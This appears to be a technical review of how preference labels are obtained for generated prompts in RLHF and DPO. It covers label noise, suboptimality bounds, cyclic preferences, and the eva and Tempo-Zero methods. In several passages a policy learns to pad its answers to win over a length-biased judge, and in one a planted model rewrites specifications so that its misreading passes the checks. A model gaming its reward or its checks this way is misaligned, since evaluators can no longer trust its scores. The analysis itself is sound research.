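# Preference labels for newly generated prompts: where they come from without a ground-truth reward, and what their errors cost

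## The training loop, its terms and the suboptimality gap

Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text, and it changes which responses the model tends to give. It uses a set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a preference label that marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known version, people supply the labels. The developer trains a second network (the reward model) on those labels to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

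The policy is the model being trained, written $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Researchers assume a ground-truth reward $r^*(x,y)$, the score that training is meant to raise, whether or not anyone can compute it. A proxy is a signal used in its place, such as a reward model's score. Some methods have a model write new prompts during training. Nobody has labelled the responses to those prompts, so the label has to come from a proxy.

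### One round of training

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop in which the policy labels its own responses. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples, six from a human-written seed set and two from earlier generated data, and a filter removes near-duplicates. The policy samples four responses to each prompt. It then acts as a judge (a language model instructed to score or compare responses) and scores each response from 0 to 5 three times, and the three scores are averaged. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, but if their scores tie, the prompt is dropped. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, then updates the policy. The next round starts from the updated policy. The experiment's two rounds produced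 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

By contrast, the original DPO method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a fixed dataset. Each prompt has two responses, and a human has judged each pair before training begins.

Each round of training needs new preference labels, which are harder to get when the prompts are new as well as the responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case where only the responses are new. In each round, its algorithm draws prompts from a fixed distribution $d_0$, samples two responses, and queries a preference from the true preference model. The analysis treats this query as free, but in practice a crowdworker has to answer it, and the paper points to developers who collected such labels about once a week. When the prompts are also new, there are no existing human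 verdicts or reference answers to use, and no user who can say what the prompt meant. Most theory covers only the easier case. Even *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward, draws every round's prompts from one fixed distribution, so its guarantees do not cover prompts that change as the model does.

Suppose a developer generates 20,000 new pairs in each round, one judge labels all of them, and people check 400. This size is realistic, since *iREPO* (2024), a related iterative method, used 15,000 prompts per iteration for one model and 20,000 for another, with feedback from humans or AI annotators, though it took its prompts from an existing dataset. At three minutes a pair, people would need 1,000 hours per round to label the whole batch. Each percentage point of error by the judge puts 200 reversed pairs into training.

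### From rewards to labels, and from labels to a policy

To learn a reward from comparisons one needs an assumption about how rewards produce labels. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the first response's reward is 1 higher than the second's, then $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so about 73% of labels favour the first. A difference of 0 gives an even split, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

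The formula depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every preference probability and the optimal policy unchanged. Preference labels therefore contain no information about whether the policy does better on one prompt than on another, which is a problem for anyone using them to choose which prompts to generate next.

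The policy should earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. The usual objective, with prompts from a distribution $D$, is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r^*(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. In practice $r^*$ is unavailable and training uses a proxy instead, so the penalty also helps keep the policy near the responses on which the proxy was accurate.

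This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r^*(x,y)/\beta)$. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and differ by 1 in reward, the odds in favor of the better one under the optimal policy are 2.7 to 1 with $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$. At a low $\beta$, a small mistake about the reward can therefore make the policy produce the wrong response almost every time.

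Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution round to get the reward from the policy:

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and hopelessly expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone and cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the labelled pairs:

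$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(u_w-u_l)\big], \qquad u_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's adjustable weights, $y_w$ is the response labelled the winner, $y_l$ is the loser, and the average is over the labelled pairs. The terms $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the two responses' implicit rewards. An implicit reward measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference policy. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss per pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The loss falls as the winner's implicit reward rises relative to the loser's.

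The loss is the same whether $y_w$ comes from a judge's guess or a careful human verdict. The gradient can make labelling errors worse, because it weights each pair by $\sigma$ applied to the difference between the loser's implicit reward and the winner's (loser minus winner), which is large when the policy ranks the pair against its label. This helps when the label is right, but if the label is wrong and the policy has learned the correct order from other pairs, the mislabelled pair gets more weight than similar pairs with correct labels.

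### The suboptimality gap

A guarantee for a trained policy usually takes the form of a bound on the suboptimality gap: the expected ground-truth reward of the best policy minus that of the trained policy $\hat\pi$,

$$\mathrm{Gap}_D = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r^*(x,y)].$$

Papers define the suboptimality gap differently, which matters when comparing their bounds. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the plain reward, as above, but take $\pi^*$ to be the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. Xiong and colleagues use the same $\pi^*$ but also include the KL penalty in $J$, so they compare $J_\beta(\pi^*)$ with $J_\beta(\hat\pi)$. Unlike this penalized gap, the plain gap can be negative, because a policy that drifts further from the reference than $\pi^*$ does may collect more reward.

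The penalized version also shows where bad labels do their damage. Suppose training has produced an estimated reward $\hat r$ (for DPO, the implicit one) and $\hat\pi$ is the optimal policy for it. Two lemmas of Xiong and colleagues then combine into

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\Big].$$

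The first term is large when the estimate $\hat r$ undervalues the responses that the best policy would give. The second is large when $\hat r$ overvalues the responses that the trained policy gives. The second is the greater concern because training selects responses for a high $\hat r$. Label errors affect the gap only through $\hat r$, and they matter only on prompts that $D$ contains.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) allows the prompt distribution $D$ to be that of the training data, the test data or a held-out set, depending on what one wants to evaluate. With a fixed human dataset, the choice often matters little, because a developer can hold back part of the same pool. Generated prompts, however, come from the distribution $G$ that the prompt-writing model produces in the current round, which need not match the distribution $U$ of prompts from the people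 who will use the model. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) averages regret over the generated prompts but names a separate target distribution, which may be unknown.

Invented figures show how much the two averages can differ. Suppose the gap is 0.05 on writing tasks and 0.40 on mathematics. If 10% of users' prompts are mathematics and the rest are writing, the average gap on their prompts is $0.9\times0.05 + 0.1\times0.40 = 0.085$. If only 2% of the generator's prompts are mathematics, the average gap on those prompts is 0.057, which makes the policy look better than it is for users. The generator also changes between rounds. If it drifts towards easy prompts, the measured gap shrinks even if the policy stays the same.

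One can turn a bound under $G$ into a looser one under $U$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy on every prompt, the penalized gap is non-negative on every prompt, so the gap under $U$ is at most $C$ times the gap under $G$, where $C$ is the largest ratio $U(x)/G(x)$ over all prompts. In the example, $C$ is $0.10/0.02 = 5$. If users ask for something that the generator never produces, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no information. This is the problem of coverage, meaning how well the labelled data represent the prompts and responses on which the policy will be judged. Chaudhari and colleagues define context coverage as the share of all possible prompts for which human feedback exists, and call it extremely small in practice. New prompts can widen the range the policy trains on, but they don't increase that share until a person labels some of them.

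### Disagreement, random error and systematic error

Several things can lead an auditor to think that a label marks the worse response as preferred, and they call for different treatment.

A label that favours the lower-reward response may be an honest minority view. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of labels favour that response when the reward difference is 1, even if nobody makes a mistake. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model served as the ground truth. Labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model contradicted its ranking in 33.6% of 300,000 pairs, although the labelling worked as designed. Such disagreement is useful because a learner can estimate the difference in reward from the split between majority and minority. If one response won every comparison, the DPO loss would keep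 falling however large the margin grew. A single judge that always returns the same verdict on a pair produces such one-sided data, and the 20,000 pairs in the running example are likely to contain less visible disagreement than human labels would.

Real disagreement is also more complex than the model assumes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of annotator disagreement into ten categories and found that factors such as underspecified tasks and response style explained most cases, which makes it hard to treat disagreement as simple noise. If half the annotators want a short answer and half want a full one, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward difference near zero, even though none of them is indifferent. This problem may well be worse for generated prompts, because there is no user whose intention could settle what an underspecified prompt means.

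Random error is a label flip that is independent of other flips and less likely than a correct label. For example, a person might select the wrong response by accident, or a judge's sampled verdict might happen to be wrong. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a label names the worse response as the better one. When it is settled which response is better, every such label is an error. When opinions legitimately differ, we need to distinguish flips from disagreement. Chowdhury and colleagues do this by first drawing a preference from the Bradley–Terry model and then reversing it with probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Their bound on the suboptimality gap loosens as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates its labeller in the same order, first drawing a preference using the logistic function of the reward difference and then applying an independent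 flip.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a reward difference of 1, the better response wins with probability $0.9\times0.731 + 0.1\times0.269 = 0.685$. The share of labels that favor the worse response rises from 27% to 31.5%, which few audits of close pairs would notice. For a reward difference of 5, the share rises from 0.7% to 10.5%, so random error is easier to detect on clear-cut pairs. A learner that ignores the flips still ranks the responses correctly, but it estimates the difference of 1 as 0.78 and the difference of 5 as 2.1.

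Systematic error can reverse the order. It recurs on the same kind of prompt or response, so more labels from the same source do not remove it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two human cases, a labeller who takes length for helpfulness and one who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, cite similar habits in language-model judges, namely verbosity and sycophancy, and their analysis puts the difference into a formula. For training on judge labels alone, the mean squared error of the gradient is

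$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of judge-labelled examples in the batch, $\sigma_f^2$ the variance of the gradient from one example, and $B$ the distance between the average gradient under the judge's labels and under the true ones. Four times as many labels cut the second term to a quarter and leave $B$ where it was. (Uncorrected random flips also add to $B$, through the shrunken margins, but that part follows a known form once $\varepsilon$ is known.)

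In the running example, suppose the shorter response is better in 4,000 of the 20,000 pairs, the judge picks the longer one in 3,000 of those, and it makes no other mistakes. Its overall flip rate is 15%. Random errors at that rate would leave about 85% of the labels correct on every kind of pair, but this judge mislabels 75% of the pairs where the shorter response is better, so the policy learns to pad its answers. Labeling a second batch of 20,000 with the same judge would add 3,000 more errors in the same direction.

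## Deciding whether the new prompts have a ground-truth reward

The suboptimality gap compares two policies on a ground-truth reward, so it means something only if there is such a reward. For newly generated prompts this is an open question, and the answer can differ between prompts in the same batch. A developer can settle it by asking, for each kind of prompt:

1. Can a program, a proof checker or a calculation decide whether a response is correct? If so, the result of that check is the reward.
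2. If no check exists, could one score per response explain people's preferences? If so, the developer can assume a latent reward that nobody can compute and treat the preferences as evidence of it.
3. If no single score fits the preferences, there is no reward to maximize, and training needs a different target.

### Answers that a program can check

When responses can be checked, $r^*$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. A pair of responses gets a preference label if exactly one is correct, and no label otherwise. The suboptimality gap is then the best policy's accuracy minus the trained policy's. If the best policy answers everything correctly, the gap equals the trained policy's error rate, which you can measure by running the checks on held-out prompts.

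*Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) builds checks of this kind for questions about videos. A program from one of twelve hand-designed families, such as billiards, dominoes or a shell game, records every event as it runs. That record supplies both the video and a set of facts about it, each with its correct answer. The policy picks a fact and writes a question about it, including the wrong options. It also answers each question eight times, in a separate role without access to the record. Between rounds, the policy can select a change to the program's rules, such as how a ball bounces off the cushion. Running the program again produces new videos and new correct answers without any labelling.

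The model receives only sampled frames, so an answer can be true of the simulation but false of those frames. In the hardest videos, 28.6% of recorded events begin and end between two frames. Zhu and colleagues therefore recomputed every answer from the frames and discarded 403 of 49,525 facts. In the most common disagreement, the simulation had three events but the frames showed only two.

They then compared these execution labels with majority voting, which takes the model's most frequent answer as the label. On 7,420 groups of eight answers, the vote would have given a wrong label to 52.5%. Another 8.8% were ties, so 38.7% of groups would have got a correct label. In 26.3% of all groups, at least one answer was correct but lost the vote. In 14.8%, all eight answers agreed on a wrong option, so keeping only unanimous votes would not have removed those errors. The share of wrong labels was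 56.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

These questions were hard for the models. Most had four to six options, and the reward for writing questions favoured those the model answered correctly about half the time. The 8-billion-parameter model began with 25.9% accuracy on held-out questions. Voting should do much better on questions the model usually answers correctly.

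The comparison also counts labels but doesn't train a model on the votes. Video-Zero is a self-play method that derives its evidence from the model's own predictions. Tempo-Zero beat it by an average of 1.5 points with the smaller model and 4.7 with the larger on four tests of locating events in time. But Video-Zero trains on recorded videos, so the two methods differ in more than their labels.

### When an executed answer repeats a misreading

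People wrote the programs that produce Tempo-Zero's labels. In many self-play methods, the model writes both the question and the program, so the program's output may not be the correct answer to the question. Suppose the question asks how many values in the list 3, 7, 7, 12 are at most 7. The correct answer is 3. If the model takes "at most" to mean "less than", its program prints 1, and the method uses 1 as the correct answer.

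Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to make this misreading. In each round, the model wrote one-sentence specifications, a program for each and an input to run it on. It then answered each task eight times from the specification and input alone, and trained on the answers that matched the answer key. The loop kept only tasks that the model solved between one and seven times.

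Chauhan and colleagues audited 1,302 "at most" tasks, and the executed key contained the misreading in all of them. After three rounds of training on such keys, the model gave the true answer in at most 3% of test samples. When the model from before the misreading was planted wrote the program from the same specification, the share of true answers rose to between 23% and 58% across four runs. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the first result is close to true by construction. The second is an upper bound on how much an independent key can help, because they knew that the earlier model did not share the planted error.

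Execution did correct a different kind of mistake, in which the model wrote a valid program but mispredicted its output. The original model often predicted that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, when it gives 54. Training on answer keys produced by running the programs cut this error from about 61% of test samples to 4%. But if the model makes a mistake when translating the task into code, the program is wrong and the generated key repeats the mistake. Proof checkers have the same limit, since they verify a formal statement but not whether it matches the question in English.

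An independent author reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. When asked for "the k-th smallest" value, the unplanted model mistakenly counted from zero in 5% to 34% of tasks, depending on the run.

Even with a correct key, training needs some correct responses to reward. The experimenters had also planted the counting-from-zero error, and the model made it almost every time. In one run, the independent key was right on 395 of 428 such tasks in the first round, but the filter admitted only one task for training. After six rounds, the error rate had fallen only from 100% to 96%. Preference pairs have the same problem because each needs a correct and an incorrect response. If the model is right 1% of the time, eight samples per prompt will include a correct response for only about 8% of prompts.

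Successful corrections had side effects. In the longest run, the share of true answers on "at most" tasks reached 88%. But on lists that did not contain the limit, where the old misreading had been harmless, the share of answers that counted too many values rose from 7% to 46%. Only 4 of the 10,924 generated tasks covered that case. When the experimenters asked for such tasks, the planted model kept the limit in the list and sometimes rewrote the specification to exclude it from the count. Any key that follows the rewritten specification then matches the misreading.

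Before a developer treats a generated prompt as checkable, someone other than the prompt's author should write the check, and the check should be tested on inputs where likely misreadings of the prompt would change the answer. The evidence for how much this matters comes from one small model and two random seeds, but the mechanism does not depend on model size.

### What an assumed reward commits one to

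Many generated prompts ask for advice, explanations or prose that no program can grade. The usual assumption is that $r^*$ exists anyway and can be inferred from people's preferences using the Bradley–Terry model. This is a much stronger assumption than that some responses are better than others.

The model determines preferences that nobody has measured. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Each preference implies a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. The difference between A and C is then 0.811, so under the model people must prefer A to C 69% of the time.

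The assumption also treats disagreement between people as variation around one shared score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators as one way this fails. It also cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of annotator who made them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. The formula also has to hold for every prompt, including generated prompts for which no person has compared responses.

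*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the best-fitting reward depends on the responses in the data. In a loop that samples new responses each round, the fitted reward can therefore change even if nobody's preferences do. If the model is exactly right, enough data recover the same reward differences whichever responses people compare.

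Suboptimality here means a difference in expected latent reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.405 between two single responses corresponds to a 60–40 preference, but the difference in expected reward between two policies doesn't determine how often people prefer one to the other. Suppose one policy gives a response with reward 10 a quarter of the time and reward 0 otherwise, while another always gives reward 1. The first has the higher average reward, 2.5 against 1, yet people would prefer its response only 45% of the time. Munos and colleagues make the general point that maximizing the reward can conflict with maximizing the chance of winning even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly.

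Researchers can't measure this gap directly because nobody can compute the latent reward. In experiments, they instead use a large reward model as a gold reward model, treating its score as $r^*$ and generating labels from it. They train a policy or a smaller reward model on those labels, then evaluate the result with the gold score. The simulation by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used this method. It lets researchers set the flip rate exactly and calculate the gap, neither of which is possible with human preferences.

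Experiments with a gold model can show how a training method behaves if a latent reward exists, but they can't show that one does. The gold model gives every response a single score, so its ranking can never contain a cycle. It also has its own errors. For example, if it favours long answers, a policy that pads its answers will look better in the experiment than it would to people.

### Preferences that no score can reproduce

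Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model this requires

$$r_A - r_B = r_B - r_C = r_C - r_A = 0.405.$$

The three differences must add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Here they add up to 1.216, so no rewards fit. Replacing the logistic function with another increasing function does not help, since A would still need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

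A reward model trained on these preferences still returns scores. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per label, against 0.673 for a model that predicts the true percentages, a difference that is easy to miss in a training curve. If the data contain only A–B and B–C pairs, the model ranks A first and predicts that people prefer A to C 69% of the time, when they actually prefer C 60% of the time.

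This can happen even if nobody in the population is inconsistent. Suppose 20% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 20% rank them B, C, A, another 20% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 40% choose at random. In each comparison, two of the three groups prefer the same response, so it gets 40% from them and 20% from the random choosers, for a total of 60%.

One can still ask for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Munos and colleagues define the target as

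$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This treats training as a game between two policies. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls this solution a minimax winner, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the term von Neumann winner.

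In the example, a policy that always answers A loses to C 60% of the time. A policy that picks A, B or C with equal probability does better. Against A, it wins 50% of the time when it picks A, 40% when it picks B and 60% when it picks C, which averages 50%. It also wins half the time against B and C, so no other policy beats it more than half the time.

Suboptimality then becomes the largest margin by which any rival wins:

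$$\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

It is 0.10 for the policy that always answers A and zero for the equal mixture. A bound on the reward gap gives no information about this quantity when preferences cycle, because the reward in the bound doesn't exist.

Training for this target needs a preference model that evaluates both responses together. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one type, which represents each response by a vector instead of a score. This permits cycles. For example, A, B and C can sit at equal distances around a circle, with each beating the next one clockwise.

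Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD algorithm compares the policy's responses with those of a mixture between the policy and its reference version, and rewards the policy for winning. With a KL penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. They prove that Nash-MD converges to it in the idealized case where the algorithm can set every response's probability directly. On a summarization task, a large language model acting as judge preferred one version of Nash-MD to a standard RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. They don't conclude from this that Nash-MD is better, because the two methods relied on different learned models.

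The equilibrium is also more stable when opinion divides almost evenly. In a three-group example by Munos and colleagues, a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes the reward-maximizing policy switch entirely from one response to another, while the equilibrium mixture barely changes. But the equilibrium depends on how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Each user also receives only one response drawn from the mixture, and it may be the one they like least.

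### Evidence for and against a single score

Ordinary preference data cannot reveal a cycle because it has only two responses per prompt, as in the running example's 20,000 pairs. Testing for cycles takes at least three responses per prompt, with judgments on all three pairs.

Finding some cycles isn't enough either, because noisy judgments produce them even when there is a true reward. With one judgment per pair, a quarter of all triples come out cyclic if people choose at random. The 60% cycle above produces cyclic triples 28% of the time ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3$), but a true Bradley–Terry reward with preferences of 60%, 60% and 69% still produces them 22% of the time. The running example's 400 human checks would cover 133 triples, giving a sampling error of nearly 4 percentage points, which is too large to separate 22% from 28% reliably. Testing a single prompt also takes many judgments, since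 each pair needs about 100 to put a 60% preference two standard errors above an even split.

The observed share of cycles should therefore be compared with the share that a single score plus chance would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models' film preferences. It compares the share of cyclic triples with the shares expected from coin flips and from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, then checks how well the fitted model predicts pairs left out of the fit.

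Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a broader test. Suppose choices come from one score per item plus independent noise. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. Across seven language models and four tasks, they found more violations than a single score could explain, even with the wording and order of presentation held fixed.

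Such violations in a judge's choices do not prove that no ground-truth reward exists. One of the tasks, saying which of two American cities has more people, has a correct answer, yet most models were inconsistent on it too. Chawla and colleagues fitted several rankings to one model's choices, and Denver, the 19th largest city, came third in two of them and 41st in the dominant one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) examined transitivity in language-model judges of long-form answers, along with their position and length biases. The test has to use human judgments, because a cycle in a judge's choices may come from the judge's own errors even if the people whose preferences it should predict are consistent.

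Human data can also mix several consistent views. In choices about whom a runaway car should hit, Chawla and colleagues' model divided human answers into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ranking with the most weight gave priority to children and pregnant women, while the second gave priority to doctors and executives over them. But this division depends on the form of the fitted model, and Chawla and colleagues note that correlated noise could look the same. The 60% cycle is ambiguous in the same way, since it could come from three consistent groups plus some random choosers, or from identical people who each favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

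Asking the same people to judge all three pairs more than once helps to separate these cases. If each group has a consistent ranking, the developer can state the intended audience in the prompt and assume a separate latent reward for each audience. This does not work if individuals' own preferences are cyclic.

When preferences fail the test, the solution may still be a single response rather than a mixture. Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. One score plus independent noise cannot produce these figures, but most people still prefer A to each alternative, so A is the Nash solution. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair would rank B first because B is preferred to C so often.

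Most developers will not have enough human judgments to determine whether a latent reward exists for each kind of prompt. They can still have people compare the trained policy with several rivals, such as earlier versions and policies trained on other label sources. If any rival reliably wins more than half the time, the trained policy falls short of the Nash target. If a latent reward exists, the trained policy also falls short of the highest-reward policy, because under the Bradley–Terry model no response beats the highest-reward response more than half the time.

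## Taking labels from a separate reward model or judge

When no program can check the responses to a generated prompt, a developer can have a separate reward model or judge compare them. Either is cheap enough to run on every pair in every round, but a labeller that never changes limits how far the policy can improve. The developer also has to choose the labeller before the prompts exist, without knowing how well it will judge responses to them.

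### How eva writes and labels prompts

Ye and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a method called eva around such a labeller. A creator writes prompts, and a solver, which is the policy, learns to answer them. In the DPO version, the policy is Gemma-2-9B-it after one ordinary DPO round on 10,000 mostly human-written prompts. Each later round has four steps:

1. The policy samples six responses to each current prompt, and a reward model scores them. The prompt's informativeness is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, $\max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i)$.
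2. The creator samples a quarter of the prompts, with probability proportional to informativeness.
3. A language model rewrites the selected prompts, for example by adding a constraint or a reasoning step, or by moving the idea to a new topic. Rewritten prompts make up 80% of the next training set and old ones the other 20%.
4. The policy samples six responses to each prompt in the new set. The reward model scores them, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, and DPO updates the policy.

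If the scores for one prompt run from 0.10 to 0.16 and those for another from 0.10 to 0.13, the first prompt is twice as likely to be selected. Informativeness is a rough estimate of the suboptimality gap on each prompt, using the best of the six responses in place of the unknown best policy. A prompt whose six responses all score the same gives DPO nothing to learn from. A wide spread of scores suggests that the policy can already produce a much better response than it sometimes does, though it can also mean that the reward model scored one of the six incorrectly.

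The reward model's scores therefore determine which prompts enter training as well as which response wins. Ye and colleagues assume that these scores are the ground-truth reward, and they keep the model fixed throughout. The default is ArmoRM-8B. They call a fixed reward model the de facto practice in industry, but warn that eva can generate prompts outside the model's training distribution, in which case the model would need continual retraining.

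### How much eva gains, and on which tests

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, eva raised the policy's win rate from 51.6% to 60.1%. Another round of DPO on 10,000 new human prompts instead gave 59.8%, so the generated prompts did about as well as human ones. Rewriting prompts chosen uniformly at random gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came without the informativeness score, which added 2.6 points. Choosing the prompts with the smallest gaps gave only 52.3%.

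The benchmark is also scored by a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which compares each response with one from an older GPT-4. If GPT-4 Turbo and ArmoRM share a bias, training toward it could raise the score and look like progress. They may both favor longer responses, for example. Average response length grew from 651 to 733 during the eva round, and to 718 with the new human prompts. In a variant with 20,000 prompts per round, the size of the running example, the eva policy averaged 826 and won 59.5% of comparisons, while the policy trained on human prompts averaged 601 and won 47.0%. These figures neither establish nor rule out that length caused the difference.

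AlpacaEval 2.0, which also uses a model as judge, reports a win rate corrected for response length. Eva raised this rate only from 55.0% to 55.4%, while training on new human prompts raised it to 55.7%. Scores on tests with fixed answers also barely changed. Accuracy went from 24.6% to 24.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 53.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that eva preserves existing abilities. But eva had shifted its prompts towards mathematics and coding, and the judge's ratings on mathematics rose over the rounds, so one might have expected accuracy to rise too.

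Ye and colleagues also report that eva's gains grow with the quality of the reward model. Their evidence is two comparisons, each between two reward models. In the first, replacing ArmoRM with a 27-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series raised the length-controlled win rate from 55.4% to 56.1% and the Arena-Hard rate from 60.1% to 60.3%, but the score on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers out of 10, fell from 8.90 to 8.75. That fall may be noise, because Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, found that MT-Bench varied too much between runs to separate two training sets that their own reward measure clearly separated. The second comparison used reward models that read both responses together. Moving from 0.4 billion to 8 billion parameters improved all three benchmarks, with Arena-Hard rising from 58.9% to 60.2%. A better reward model probably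 helps, but by far less than the 8.5 points that eva itself gained on Arena-Hard.

### Scalar and pairwise reward models

ArmoRM is a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. The response with the higher number is labeled as preferred. The model runs once per response and generates no text, so labeling 20,000 prompts with six responses each requires 120,000 short runs.

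A pairwise reward model takes both responses and returns the probability that one is better, which allows for cyclic preferences. Comparing every pair among six responses takes 15 runs per prompt, or 300,000 for the whole batch, and twice that if each pair is shown in both orders. With only two responses per prompt, there are no extra runs, because one comparison replaces two separate scores.

Scalar reward models have improved much since eva. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight of them, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on 26 million preference pairs. On a benchmark of real human preferences, their 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 77.3% of the time, compared with 60.6% for ArmoRM. At those rates, the labels on the running example's 20,000 pairs would disagree with a human's choice on 4,540 pairs with the newer model and 7,880 with ArmoRM.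 Some of these would be reasonable differences in preference rather than mistakes.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of that ambiguity by using responses that are either right or wrong. Most of its prompts are unpublished questions from real users. A labeller must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. On factual questions, the same Skywork model succeeded 84.6% of the time. Success requires ranking the correct response above all three wrong ones, so each failure means that the model got one to three of those comparisons wrong. Its accuracy on single pairs is therefore between 84.6% and 94.9%. If generated pairs were like these, between about 1,000 and 3,100 of the 20,000 labels would be wrong.

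Much of the improvement seems to come from human checking. In a trial on one stage of their data pipeline, Liu and colleagues found that filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, people who only read the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while people who had guidelines and could search the web, consult other models or have code executed added 3.2. Training a reward model on a judge's unaided labels is therefore unlikely to make it much more accurate.

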